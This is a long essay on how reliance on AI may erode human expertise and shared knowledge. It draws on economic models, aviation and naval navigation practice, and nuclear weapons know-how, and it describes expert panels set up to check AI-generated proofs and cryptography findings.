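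But people who learn this way still need errors to find and someone to tell them when they miss one, and a good AI makes few errors. Someone who reviews 20 answers a week from an AI that is right 99% of the time will come across about ten mistakes a year, and may never learn of the ones they miss. If the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, they will come across about one a year. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because those people so rarely have to step in.

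### How knowledge could narrow

If skills do depend on use, it matters how far individual choices could reduce them. Economists and other researchers have modeled a similar problem, the loss of shared knowledge.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round of a simulation, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's sample, or do neither. The AI's samples come only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. The latest 100 samples make up the public's picture of the curve, and people earn more if their sample moves this picture closer to the true curve. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the public's picture covers everything there is to know.

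Peterson measured how far this picture was from the truth, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance ended at 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. In medicine, the knowledge lost from the tails might include the fact that a usually safe drug combination is dangerous for people with kidney disease.

The curve is only a metaphor, so these numbers aren't forecasts. They also depend on how much the AI leaves out. When its samples covered everything within two standard deviations of the average, the effect was minimal. People also did better when they learned quickly how valuable rare knowledge was, because they then sought out more of it. Without new generations, the tails became thinner, but the loss didn't keep growing.

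### How knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model the shared loss more directly. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how drugs act in the body, and knowledge of the particular case, such as which drugs this patient takes. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who work on a case learn about it and add a little to the general knowledge that everyone later shares. Each person's addition is so small that they ignore it when deciding how hard to work. The AI supplies knowledge of the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

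General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is the amount of it now, the amount in the next period is

*X*′ = 1 / (*S* + 1 / (*X* + *k* × *I* × *e*))

where *S* is how fast the world changes, *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *k* is how much their effort adds. A more accurate AI reduces *e*, because people gain less by studying a case that the AI has already studied. General knowledge then falls. That makes studying a case even less worthwhile, so effort falls again.

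Whether this spiral ends at zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. The threshold in the model is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34%.

The 4 comes from the case where very little general knowledge, *X*, is left. The effort needed to maintain it is then roughly proportional to *X*², and the reward for effort to the square root of *X*. If *X* falls to a quarter of its level, the effort needed falls to a sixteenth and the reward falls by half. With an elasticity of 3, people's effort falls to an eighth. This is a smaller drop than in the effort needed, so general knowledge eventually recovers. With an elasticity of 5, people's effort falls to a thirty-second, and general knowledge keeps shrinking.

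If the elasticity is below 4, a more accurate AI reduces society's general knowledge but doesn't trap it at zero. If it is above 4, there can be a tipping point, a starting level of general knowledge below which a society loses all of it and above which it keeps a good deal. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every society ends up with none. In both cases, under a technical assumption, people are best off with an AI of limited accuracy.

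Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider making the AI's advice less accurate on purpose. When effort is highly elastic, the best policy of this kind would suspend the advice until general knowledge had recovered, and then permanently limit its accuracy. Current patients would get worse advice to benefit future patients, which would be hard to defend to anyone harmed by it. Their other recommendation, giving people better ways to share what they learn, is easier to accept. In the model, this always helps and makes collapse less likely.

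Using AI to do the sharing can backfire, however. In another model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that replacing specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate about at least one thing (*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*).

### What the collapse model leaves out

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. It probably varies between fields. Doctors have to complete years of training whether or not AI makes it less rewarding, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such rules can prevent a collapse.

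Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. That assumption is already false in mathematics, where AI has discovered faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which AI makes discoveries. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But discoveries by AI don't preserve people's ability to check them, so a society could have more theorems and drugs each year while fewer people could find mistakes in them.

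The best-known evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. They point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, or using the time they save to solve harder problems. If so, the knowledge still exists, but strangers can't find or correct it when it stays in a private chat.

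### When AI learns from people who ask AI

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) models an AI that learns from what people write, while those people increasingly get their facts from the AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1. Finding it yourself always works but subtracts 0.3 from that value, while asking the AI subtracts nothing. Suppose also that 5% of facts change between one version of the AI and the next.

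As long as the AI is right more than 70% of the time, people do better by asking it than by finding things out for themselves. More people therefore ask, less of what they write is newly discovered, and the next version of the AI is less accurate. This decline stops when the AI is right 70% of the time, because people then do equally well either way. Everyone is then exactly as well off as before the AI existed. Le takes this result, called Rogers' paradox, from a 1988 model of how people copy each other. About 12% of the AI's training text must still come from people who found things out for themselves.

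The result is less bleak if some people find learning harder than others. Those who find it hardest gain from the AI, and the others are no worse off. Everyone can gain if checking reduces the payoff only slightly. When checking an answer reduces it by 0.05, and people find out the truth for themselves whenever the AI is wrong, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to about 0.93 and stays there.

With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.21. Le holds the costs constant, but they would rise if people lost their skills. If the cost of checking rose from 0.05 to 0.25, people would stop checking and the gain would disappear. If the cost of finding out also rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the AI would end up right only half the time.

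Le tested how outdated facts spread through successive versions of a small language model, but not how real people choose between asking a chatbot and finding out for themselves. A chatbot also need not depend on what people happen to write, because developers can pay experts for new data, though they have to know which experts to pay.

### Whether a few specialists are enough

*Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a 2026 reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, objects that everyone in their model learns only in order to make their own decisions. Real societies also have people whose main work is to preserve and correct what others know. The essay compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies use decades of experience to help their families. Good advice from an AI doesn't remove these people's reason to do this work. If they add even a small, steady amount to general knowledge, it can't fall to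 zero, though it could still fall very low.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) similarly argues in *The Age of De-Skilling* that it is often enough for a rarely needed skill to exist somewhere in the system. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other people could identify them. One good checker can benefit millions of people, so most patients don't need to learn pharmacology.

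This is probably the best reply to the original argument, because it means that almost everyone could defer while some people remained able to check. But a few specialists are enough only if they can find each other's mistakes and new ones replace them. Suppose a country needs 1,000 people who can spot a subtle error in a drug trial, and each works for 30 years. It then needs about 33 new ones a year. If only one trainee in 20 becomes that good, about 670 people a year need serious practice, often on routine work that an AI could do more cheaply. The grandmothers in the essay also learned from decades of ordinary experience. An employer who gives all the junior work to AI may not notice the lack of trained replacements until the senior staff retire.

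### The case that most losses do not matter

*No, AI won't deskill students* argues that losing a skill is harmful only if people still need it. Its example is long division, which hardly anyone can do confidently on paper any more or needs to. If an AI is bad at a task, people who rely on it will produce bad work and get bad marks, so they have a reason to learn the skill. If the AI is reliably good at the task, they can do without the skill, so there seems to be little to worry about in either case.

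The essay acknowledges that some students discover too late that they needed a skill, but blames the examiners who passed them. It also accepts that some things are easier to learn early, and that surgeons and pilots need certain skills in an emergency. Otherwise it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants people to keep a skill, because practising it takes time they could spend learning something more useful.

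A good deal of history supports this view. Appiah mentions slide rules, Morse code and tuning a car engine by ear, all of which most people gave up without disaster. When machines took over much of the work at a Boston bakery, the bakers lost a craft they were proud of, but they were also spared the burned arms and strained backs that came with it. A wider range of people could then do the job, though for lower pay. Appiah even defends AI in colonoscopy, despite evidence that doctors who use it may get worse at working without it. In pooled data from 24,000 patients, AI raised detection by about 20%, and a doctor who refused its help out of pride would be putting patients at risk.

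This is a strong case against preserving skills out of nostalgia. But the argument about good and bad AI holds only if somebody can tell which kind they have. According to the essay, bad marks will keep students learning "as long as bad work is recognised as bad work", so at least the examiners have to keep the skill.

Calculators are also unusually easy to trust. The rules of division never change, engineers understand the circuits, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. A chatbot that advises on medicines has to deal with new drugs, its developer may replace the model at any time, and patients have no comparably easy way to check its advice.

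### Which skills are worth keeping

Appiah thinks most deskilling is benign, but he describes two kinds that are not. Erosive deskilling is the gradual loss of basic mental or perceptual abilities with nothing gained in return, including abilities that people rarely use but need when things go wrong. Constitutive deskilling is the loss of abilities that make us human, such as judgement, imagination and empathy.

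It can be hard to tell whether a loss is benign, because it may benefit some people and harm others. A patient who stops ringing the pharmacist saves money today, but another patient may be harmed 20 years later, when a chatbot gets worse and nobody notices. Together, such choices could be erosive even though each looks benign to the person making it.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes protecting the skills that make people and communities autonomous. These include:

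- general abilities to make informed decisions throughout one's life
- skills for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions
- abilities that AI can't simulate, which the abstract says include moral thinking and decisions based on values

It gives four arguments for this: that some kinds of dependence are unhealthy, that an electromagnetic pulse could disable the machines, that autonomy is valuable, and that people have a right to an open future. The pulse argument also supports keeping practical skills such as first aid. The claim that AI can't simulate moral thinking is disputable, but the proposal doesn't depend on it, because autonomy gives people a reason to make their own moral decisions even if an AI could make them well.

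The proposal explains why students should learn to reason about evidence before they hand the job to a chatbot, but it covers specialised skills less fully. A person can be autonomous without knowing how to read a drug trial, but if nobody could read one, society would have to take its chatbots' word about medicines.

For specialised skills, a better test is whether anyone would notice if the AI got worse. Mathematicians can probably forget how to do many long calculations without harm, as long as some of them can still judge formal statements and understand the checking programs. Some endoscopists need to stay good at finding polyps without help, because otherwise nobody will know what the image reader misses. Some pharmacologists need to be able to run and criticise trials, even if patients never consult them directly.

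## How other fields have kept rarely used skills alive

If hospitals want some endoscopists to stay good at finding polyps without an image reader, those endoscopists need time and a reason to practise. Airlines, the US Navy, nuclear weapons makers and a Japanese shrine have all had to deal with rarely used skills, some much more successfully than others.

### Flying by hand

Flying skills don't all fade at the same rate. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots trained until they were proficient, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of where the plane was. US rules reflect this difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility without passengers, but only six months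 if they want to fly on instruments.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different systems. Only two of the pilots ever practised with all the automation off, but the group's hand-flying was mostly sound, if a little rusty. When they flew the arrival by hand, the pilots strayed from the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions. They missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by hand, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot.

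The pilots did worse without the flight computer, which normally keeps track of the route. They had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts, as they had all once learned to do.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Stay above the lowest permitted altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Turn to the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
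| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still work the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next.

The researchers also made some instruments give false readings, and turned off the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots said something was amiss, but five didn't look at the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training, but these seven did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

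The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Following what the computer is doing may help preserve the skill, but some pilots may just be worse at both paying attention and navigating. Like Bainbridge, Casner and colleagues doubt that people can easily stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

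Later research suggests that hand-flying also fades if pilots do too little of it. A paper published by ICAO (2024), the United Nations' aviation agency, cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hörmann in which first officers on the long-haul Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty flying by hand than those on the A320, whose shorter flights give them more landings.

Regulators have mostly responded with advice. EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, reported that some airlines required full automation at all times except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights, when the captain judges conditions suitable.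 It advises against hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless good evidence supports them.

This practice requires no extra flights, since the plane has to land anyway, but the guidance isn't binding. In 2024 the ICAO paper still described many pilots as reluctant or unable to practise. The rules for simulator training are stricter. US airlines must train pilots to hand-fly certain manoeuvres, including an approach with a failed engine and flight without a reliable airspeed reading.

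### Navigating by the stars

Before satellite navigation, sailors found their position at sea with a sextant, which measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. With the exact time, an almanac and a good deal of arithmetic, a skilled navigator can work out the ship's position to within a few miles. GPS is accurate to within yards, so the US Navy gradually stopped teaching the older method. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme dropped it in 2000 and the Naval Academy did so in 2006.

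The U.S. Navy restored lessons in celestial navigation for navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015, because GPS can fail and an enemy can jam it. It also added the subject to the manual of skills that officers must have, so that it would be harder to drop again. But Academy students got only three hours of instruction, and one of them said in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* that a person could spend a whole year learning to use a sextant in practice.

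The Navy could draw on people who had kept up celestial navigation. The Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had kept teaching it, and gCaptain's *CelNav US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* describes its cadets helping Navy crews. Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars* reports that the warship's crew had gone on teaching each other. DVIDS's *Written in the Stars* reports that the navigator who trained an aircraft carrier's crew had begun practising in 1999.

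In February 2022 the USS *Essex*, an amphibious assault ship, sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California without electronic navigation on the bridge. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, who led the voyage, describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025). The crew had practised on two earlier ocean crossings by plotting their position from the stars and comparing it with GPS. On the first day they were five miles off their planned track, but they stayed within two miles after that. Another team on board watched GPS and had orders to speak up if the ship strayed more than ten miles.

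Both leaders spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the calculations alone took three or four hours. Clouds twice left the crew without a new position for more than 15 hours. Still, the voyage showed that a crew with ordinary training could do the job after enough practice at sea.

Few crews seem to get that practice. Since 2015, the Navy has required every ship to do a day's work in celestial navigation every day. O'Donnell has asked more than 1,000 students on the Navy's course for navigators whether they had ever done it, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted it was the first thing they gave up when they had too much administrative work.

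The Navy has since lengthened the navigators' course from five weeks to seven, and ships crossing open ocean must practise on the way, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. Students learn the manual methods before the electronic ones, so that they can look at a screen and think "that doesn't look right". Instructors say graduates are more confident, but confidence is weak evidence that they would notice a mistake.

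### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Some skills are much harder to learn from a textbook than navigation is. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied such skills in nuclear weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in documents, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People usually pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who has it.

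The physicists who built the first atomic bombs underestimated how much of this knowledge they would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously.

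A country can lose tacit knowledge when the people who have it retire. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for some of its nuclear warheads, but it later stopped production and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had left.

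The agency planned to build a new plant and spend two years relearning the process there, but the plant opened about a year late. The agency had kept a small pilot plant where staff could experiment, but it stopped paying for work there after 2003 because other projects had priority, and resumed only in 2004. It spent $69 million on the production problems and finished the first refurbished warhead a year late. In a review of an earlier warhead project, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

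The agency denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it conceded that losing experienced staff had made the job harder, but said that any new plant for such a complex material would have had problems, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center blamed bad management rather than missing expertise. Bad management clearly explains some of the delay, but the agency had set aside two years to relearn the process before anything went wrong, which suggests it knew the expertise was missing.

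Better records might not have been enough. Bynum, a manager at Los Alamos, described in 2003 how the laboratory relearned to make the cores of nuclear weapons, partly by bringing people out of retirement. Staff discovered that a leaking gas pipe at the old factory had improved the product by letting in oxygen. If the old workers didn't know the leak was helping, they could hardly have recorded it in their instructions.

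Experience is even harder to replace when nobody can repeat it. Fialka, in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, writes that the weapons designer John Richter had 42 tested warheads to his credit when he retired, almost as many as China. The United States stopped underground testing in 1992, so his successors can't test whether their designs explode as predicted. Such a loss of experience can be welcome, however. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

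### Rebuilding the Ise shrine

At Ise, a Shinto shrine complex in central Japan, carpenters build new copies of the main sanctuaries every 20 years on adjacent empty plots, then take down the old buildings. Weavers, metalworkers and other craftspeople remake more than 1,500 treasures and furnishings. The first rebuilding was in 690 and the 62nd in 2013. The latest took about eight years and cost more than 50 billion yen (roughly $500 million), which the shrine paid from its own funds and donations.

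The interval is short enough that a carpenter who works from 20 to 65 will see at least two rebuildings, and can learn from older colleagues at one and teach younger ones at the next. If the shrine were rebuilt every 50 years, no carpenter would work on two, and each group would have to start without anyone who had done it before.

Civil wars did once interrupt the rebuilding of the main sanctuaries, for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, so the carpenters who resumed it had never seen it done. They could draw on records and on the carpentry they used for other buildings, but historians doubt that today's sanctuaries match the originals exactly. The skill survived the gap because people kept using most of it on other buildings. Ordinary industry used no similar skills for Fogbank, or at least none that spared the agency from relearning how to make it.

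### What makes people practise

Navy crews skip celestial navigation because skipping it has few consequences, whereas someone will notice unfinished paperwork. O'Donnell and Chlaupek want navigators to hand in the previous day's celestial work with the captain's noon report. Airline pilots have a stronger incentive to stay in practice, because a pilot who fails a proficiency check has to retrain before carrying passengers again. Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan can tell when they have cut a beam badly because it won't fit.

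Tests with consequences can also encourage people to learn only what is on the test. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that their results on these exercises may not reflect their skill at anything else. It suggests adding surprises, such as a hand-flown approach from 20 miles out with no guidance from instruments or air traffic control.

Somebody also has to keep paying for the practice when other work is more urgent. The Fogbank pilot plant was meant to prevent a delay, but its funding went to projects with closer deadlines. Ise is unusual because the rebuilding is a religious duty, so nobody has to justify the cost by predicting when the carpenters' skills will be needed. Airlines have less choice about simulator training because regulators require it of them and their competitors.

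Timing also matters. The Navy changed its mind while people who had navigated by the stars were still serving, and the weapons laboratories could still call some of their retired staff. Had they waited another forty years, both would have depended much more on documents. There are too few cases here to show which of these conditions matters most, and crafts that died out despite good teaching and steady funding are easy to overlook.

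### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The stars move predictably, so the method a sailor learned in 1999 to navigate by them still works. The carpenters at Ise aim to build the same sanctuary as last time. Finding polyps is also a fairly stable skill, so AI-free training for doctors could resemble pilots' practice at flying by hand quite closely. But people who check AI systems in general face new kinds of claims and mistakes with each model.

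Testers' success can make their job harder. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 different mistakes about medicines, and its testers can recognise 80 of them. If the developer fixes those 80, the testers will catch none of the 20 that remain. They have lost no skill, but they need to learn something new to catch the rest. In practice, fixes are incomplete and new models make some new mistakes that are easy to spot, so the share of mistakes that testers catch would fall more gradually.

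The crew of the *Essex* could also compare their plots with GPS and see at once how far off they were. Trainees who check an AI often have no such reference. An answer key can't serve as one when the AI makes fewer mistakes than the experts who wrote it, as happened with the research problems in physics.

Hand-flying and celestial navigation are also mainly backups for when a machine stops working. People who check an AI have to notice errors while it still seems to be working, as the pilots had to with the false altimeter. In 2013 the minesweeper USS *Guardian* ran aground on a reef near the Philippines, partly because a digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. According to a Navy report cited by HeraldNet, the crew had relied entirely on GPS and failed to heed lighthouses. They could have caught the error without a sextant if they had been in the habit of comparing the screen with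 what they could see.

In fields where AI advances quickly, people may need to learn skills that no earlier generation had. Hardly any mathematician in 2010 could have vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and a course that preserved everything mathematicians knew then would not have taught that skill.

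## Institutions for checking AI claims over decades

If each generation of AI makes new kinds of mistakes, a society has to keep updating how it trains the people who check AI claims. To do that, it needs institutions that keep finding out what AI gets wrong, even after their founders retire. A few exist in an early form, mostly in medicine, mathematics and cryptography.

Whether an institution for checking AI claims could last depends on who pays for it, how independent it is of AI companies, where its next checkers come from, and whether it would notice if its own work got worse. Such a decline could be hard to notice because a panel that has lost the ability to find errors will report hardly any, and so will a good panel checking a nearly perfect AI.

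### Practice and exams without AI

Some medical teachers now make students work without AI part of the time. AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* describes several methods. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho of the University of Georgia advises students in written guidance to use their brain first and AI second. At the University of Missouri, a committee reworked the curriculum so that students might, for example, check an AI's output for parts it made up.

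Students get practice at reasoning by working with their laptops closed, and practice at checking by looking for invented facts. Having them answer before they consult the AI also leaves a record of how well they do alone, so a school could compare each year's students with the previous year's with little extra work. Answering first may not be best for patients, though. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors did slightly better when the AI gave its opinion first, so a hospital could reasonably use that order even if schools teach students to answer first.

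Hospitals are also adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that staff at Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinise every AI tool before trainees can use it. This could keep out a tool that does the trainees' thinking for them. But Marchal and colleagues warn that the effects of deskilling may take years to appear, so a hospital would also need to test the trainees later. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, suggests that training programmes monitor learners' performance and keep giving them chances to put the clinical evidence together themselves.

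An endoscopy programme could go further and have trainees do their early examinations without seeing the image reader's boxes. Their supervisor could watch the boxes on a second screen, so patients would still benefit from the AI. If trainees' detection rates stop rising after about 300 examinations, as some earlier research found, then 300 is a reasonable first guess at how many examinations this stage should include.

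Experienced doctors need a different arrangement. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMCNews that medicine could learn from the simulator tests that airline pilots take every six months. He also suggests AI tools that sometimes test or coach their users. For instance, an image-reading tool could wait a few seconds before drawing a box around a polyp, to see whether the endoscopist notices it. The drawback is that the manufacturer would be measuring whether its own product weakens people's skills.

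A professional body could run the test itself, using recorded examinations that include polyps the AI missed. It would need to show one endoscopist about 110 polyps to have an 80% chance of noticing that their detection rate had fallen from 80% to 70%, which is a lot to ask of one doctor. But it could show ten polyps to each of several hundred doctors to find out whether the profession as a whole was getting worse.

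An article published by HFMA, an association for people who manage hospital finances, compares AI to electricity. Every US hospital has backup generators and an emergency plan for power cuts, so it would be prudent to have a plan for working without AI too. Staff would also need to practice working without AI, just as hospitals run their generators from time to time to make sure they start.

Somebody has to decide which skills to test. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a conference in New York where Eric Poon of Duke Health raised this question. Another speaker, the surgeon Nabil Chehade, recalled fearing that younger surgeons who had trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

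Chehade's story is a good argument against protecting a long list of skills. But surgeons could find out fairly quickly whether the new methods dealt with a complication, while a cancer that grows from a missed polyp might not appear for years. Examiners should prioritize skills whose loss would stay hidden in this way.

The main weakness of practice without AI is that it takes time from other work, so busy hospitals are likely to drop it, much as Navy crews dropped their daily star sights. AAMCNews reports little evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling, which makes an expensive programme hard to justify. A test that doctors must pass to keep their licence would be harder to skip, and the doctors' fees could pay for it. The test would reveal a decline in skill only if the examiners kept its difficulty constant. If they adjusted the pass mark so that the same share of candidates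 always passed, the whole profession could get worse without anyone noticing.

### The committee on the Yang–Mills proof

Exams can keep doctors in practice, but they can't cover a result that no one has seen before. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them.

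The committee for this proof has five members: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chair, works at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, which published the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. OpenAI approached the committee with a claim its members had not expected or asked for.

OpenAI's proof was written in Lean, so a computer could check its steps. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the formal theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, it was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

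Both findings needed people who knew the field. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, which is partly why mathematicians could accept that proof in a day. The Yang–Mills committee had to judge the statement and the proof together, and took longer:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result |
| 3 November | The committee was still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones |
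| 10 November | It released the Lean proof |
| 25 November | It reported that it had finished checking the first submission, and released everything else it held |

Other mathematicians disliked having to wait. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, described the pressure on the committee to publish and reported that the 1,147-page written proof would come later than the Lean proof. The delay was harmful because five people can easily miss something that one of several hundred readers would notice, and nobody outside the committee could test the claim while the files were secret.

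Douglas and colleagues still think a check before release is valuable, because readers then get the material together with an account of what it establishes. They suggest a short, fixed delay, but say the group that applies such a policy shouldn't also set it. They want physicists to debate the policy openly, preferably through a professional society, and have stopped delaying releases in the meantime. This seems sensible, since a professional society would still exist after the five members had retired.

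The committee could not assess everything it received. It released the rest labelled as unassessed, with a list of the problems it knew about. Other researchers have also sent in work on the theory, and the committee can't promise to review all of it.

### Who pays for reviewers

Five senior physicists took about a month to check one important claim. OpenAI's mathematics repository listed 719 manuscripts in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Reviewing them all at that rate would take about 300 years of expert work. The physicists surely didn't work on the proof full-time, and most manuscripts matter less, but even a tenth of that effort would be about 30 years of work to review what one company had listed by that date.

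The money for this is limited. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI, partly by paying them to evaluate research produced by AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation are contributing the money and resources. If all of it went on salaries at $200,000 a year, it would pay for 75 person-years of work. That would cover the lower estimate of the current backlog, but not a similar number of manuscripts every few months.

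Two of the three funders also make the systems whose work the mathematicians will evaluate. The headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links OpenAI's share to complaints from mathematicians, so the company may have less reason to pay if the complaints die down. A foundation can protect reviewers from financial pressure if it receives the money in advance and the companies can't withdraw it after an unwelcome verdict.

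The same concern applies to a group that OpenAI set up in September to advise it on reviewing and announcing AI results. By then, an OpenAI model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, less than a month after its training began. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* calls the group independent. A group can advise the company that created it independently if it can publish criticism without permission. The Yang–Mills committee did this when it wrote that OpenAI's theorem was too weak and its credits inadequate. But OpenAI decided which experts to approach and which claims to send them.

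It is unclear who will do this work in 20 years. Douglas and colleagues plan to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help others understand the results. They could also have a younger mathematician work beside each senior one, as young carpenters do at the Ise shrine, to make succession more likely. A panel would also need a way to tell whether its judgement was getting worse, since it sees few claims and has no answer key. An outside body could test it by occasionally sending it a theorem with a subtle mistake in one of the definitions.

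### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Cryptographers faced a claim that was more urgent because it concerned systems already in use. On 16 November, Anthropic shared new results on lattice cryptography with several experts. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in grids with a very large number of dimensions and is designed to resist quantum computers.

Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which included those experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group was newly formed and had 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. As with the Yang–Mills committee, the company chose who would see the claim first.

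The most important result was a new quantum attack on some lattices with a regular structure. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices of this kind. The group found that breaking these standards with the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which already need far more than anyone has. The new attack would outperform the known ones only on much larger problems.

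A mathematical breakthrough may leave today's systems as safe as before, and a layperson who hears only about the breakthrough can't tell whether it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log₂ *n*)². The new attack is much slower when *n* is 256 (2⁶⁴⁰ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶) but much faster when *n* is 4,096 (2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶). If today's systems use problems of size 256, the new attack doesn't make them any less safe.

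The group could not assess how far the attack might improve. It expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It also relied on Anthropic's word for one reassuring claim, that the company had found no better attack for ordinary computers. Cryptographers can't check that claim the way they can check an attack that somebody shows them.

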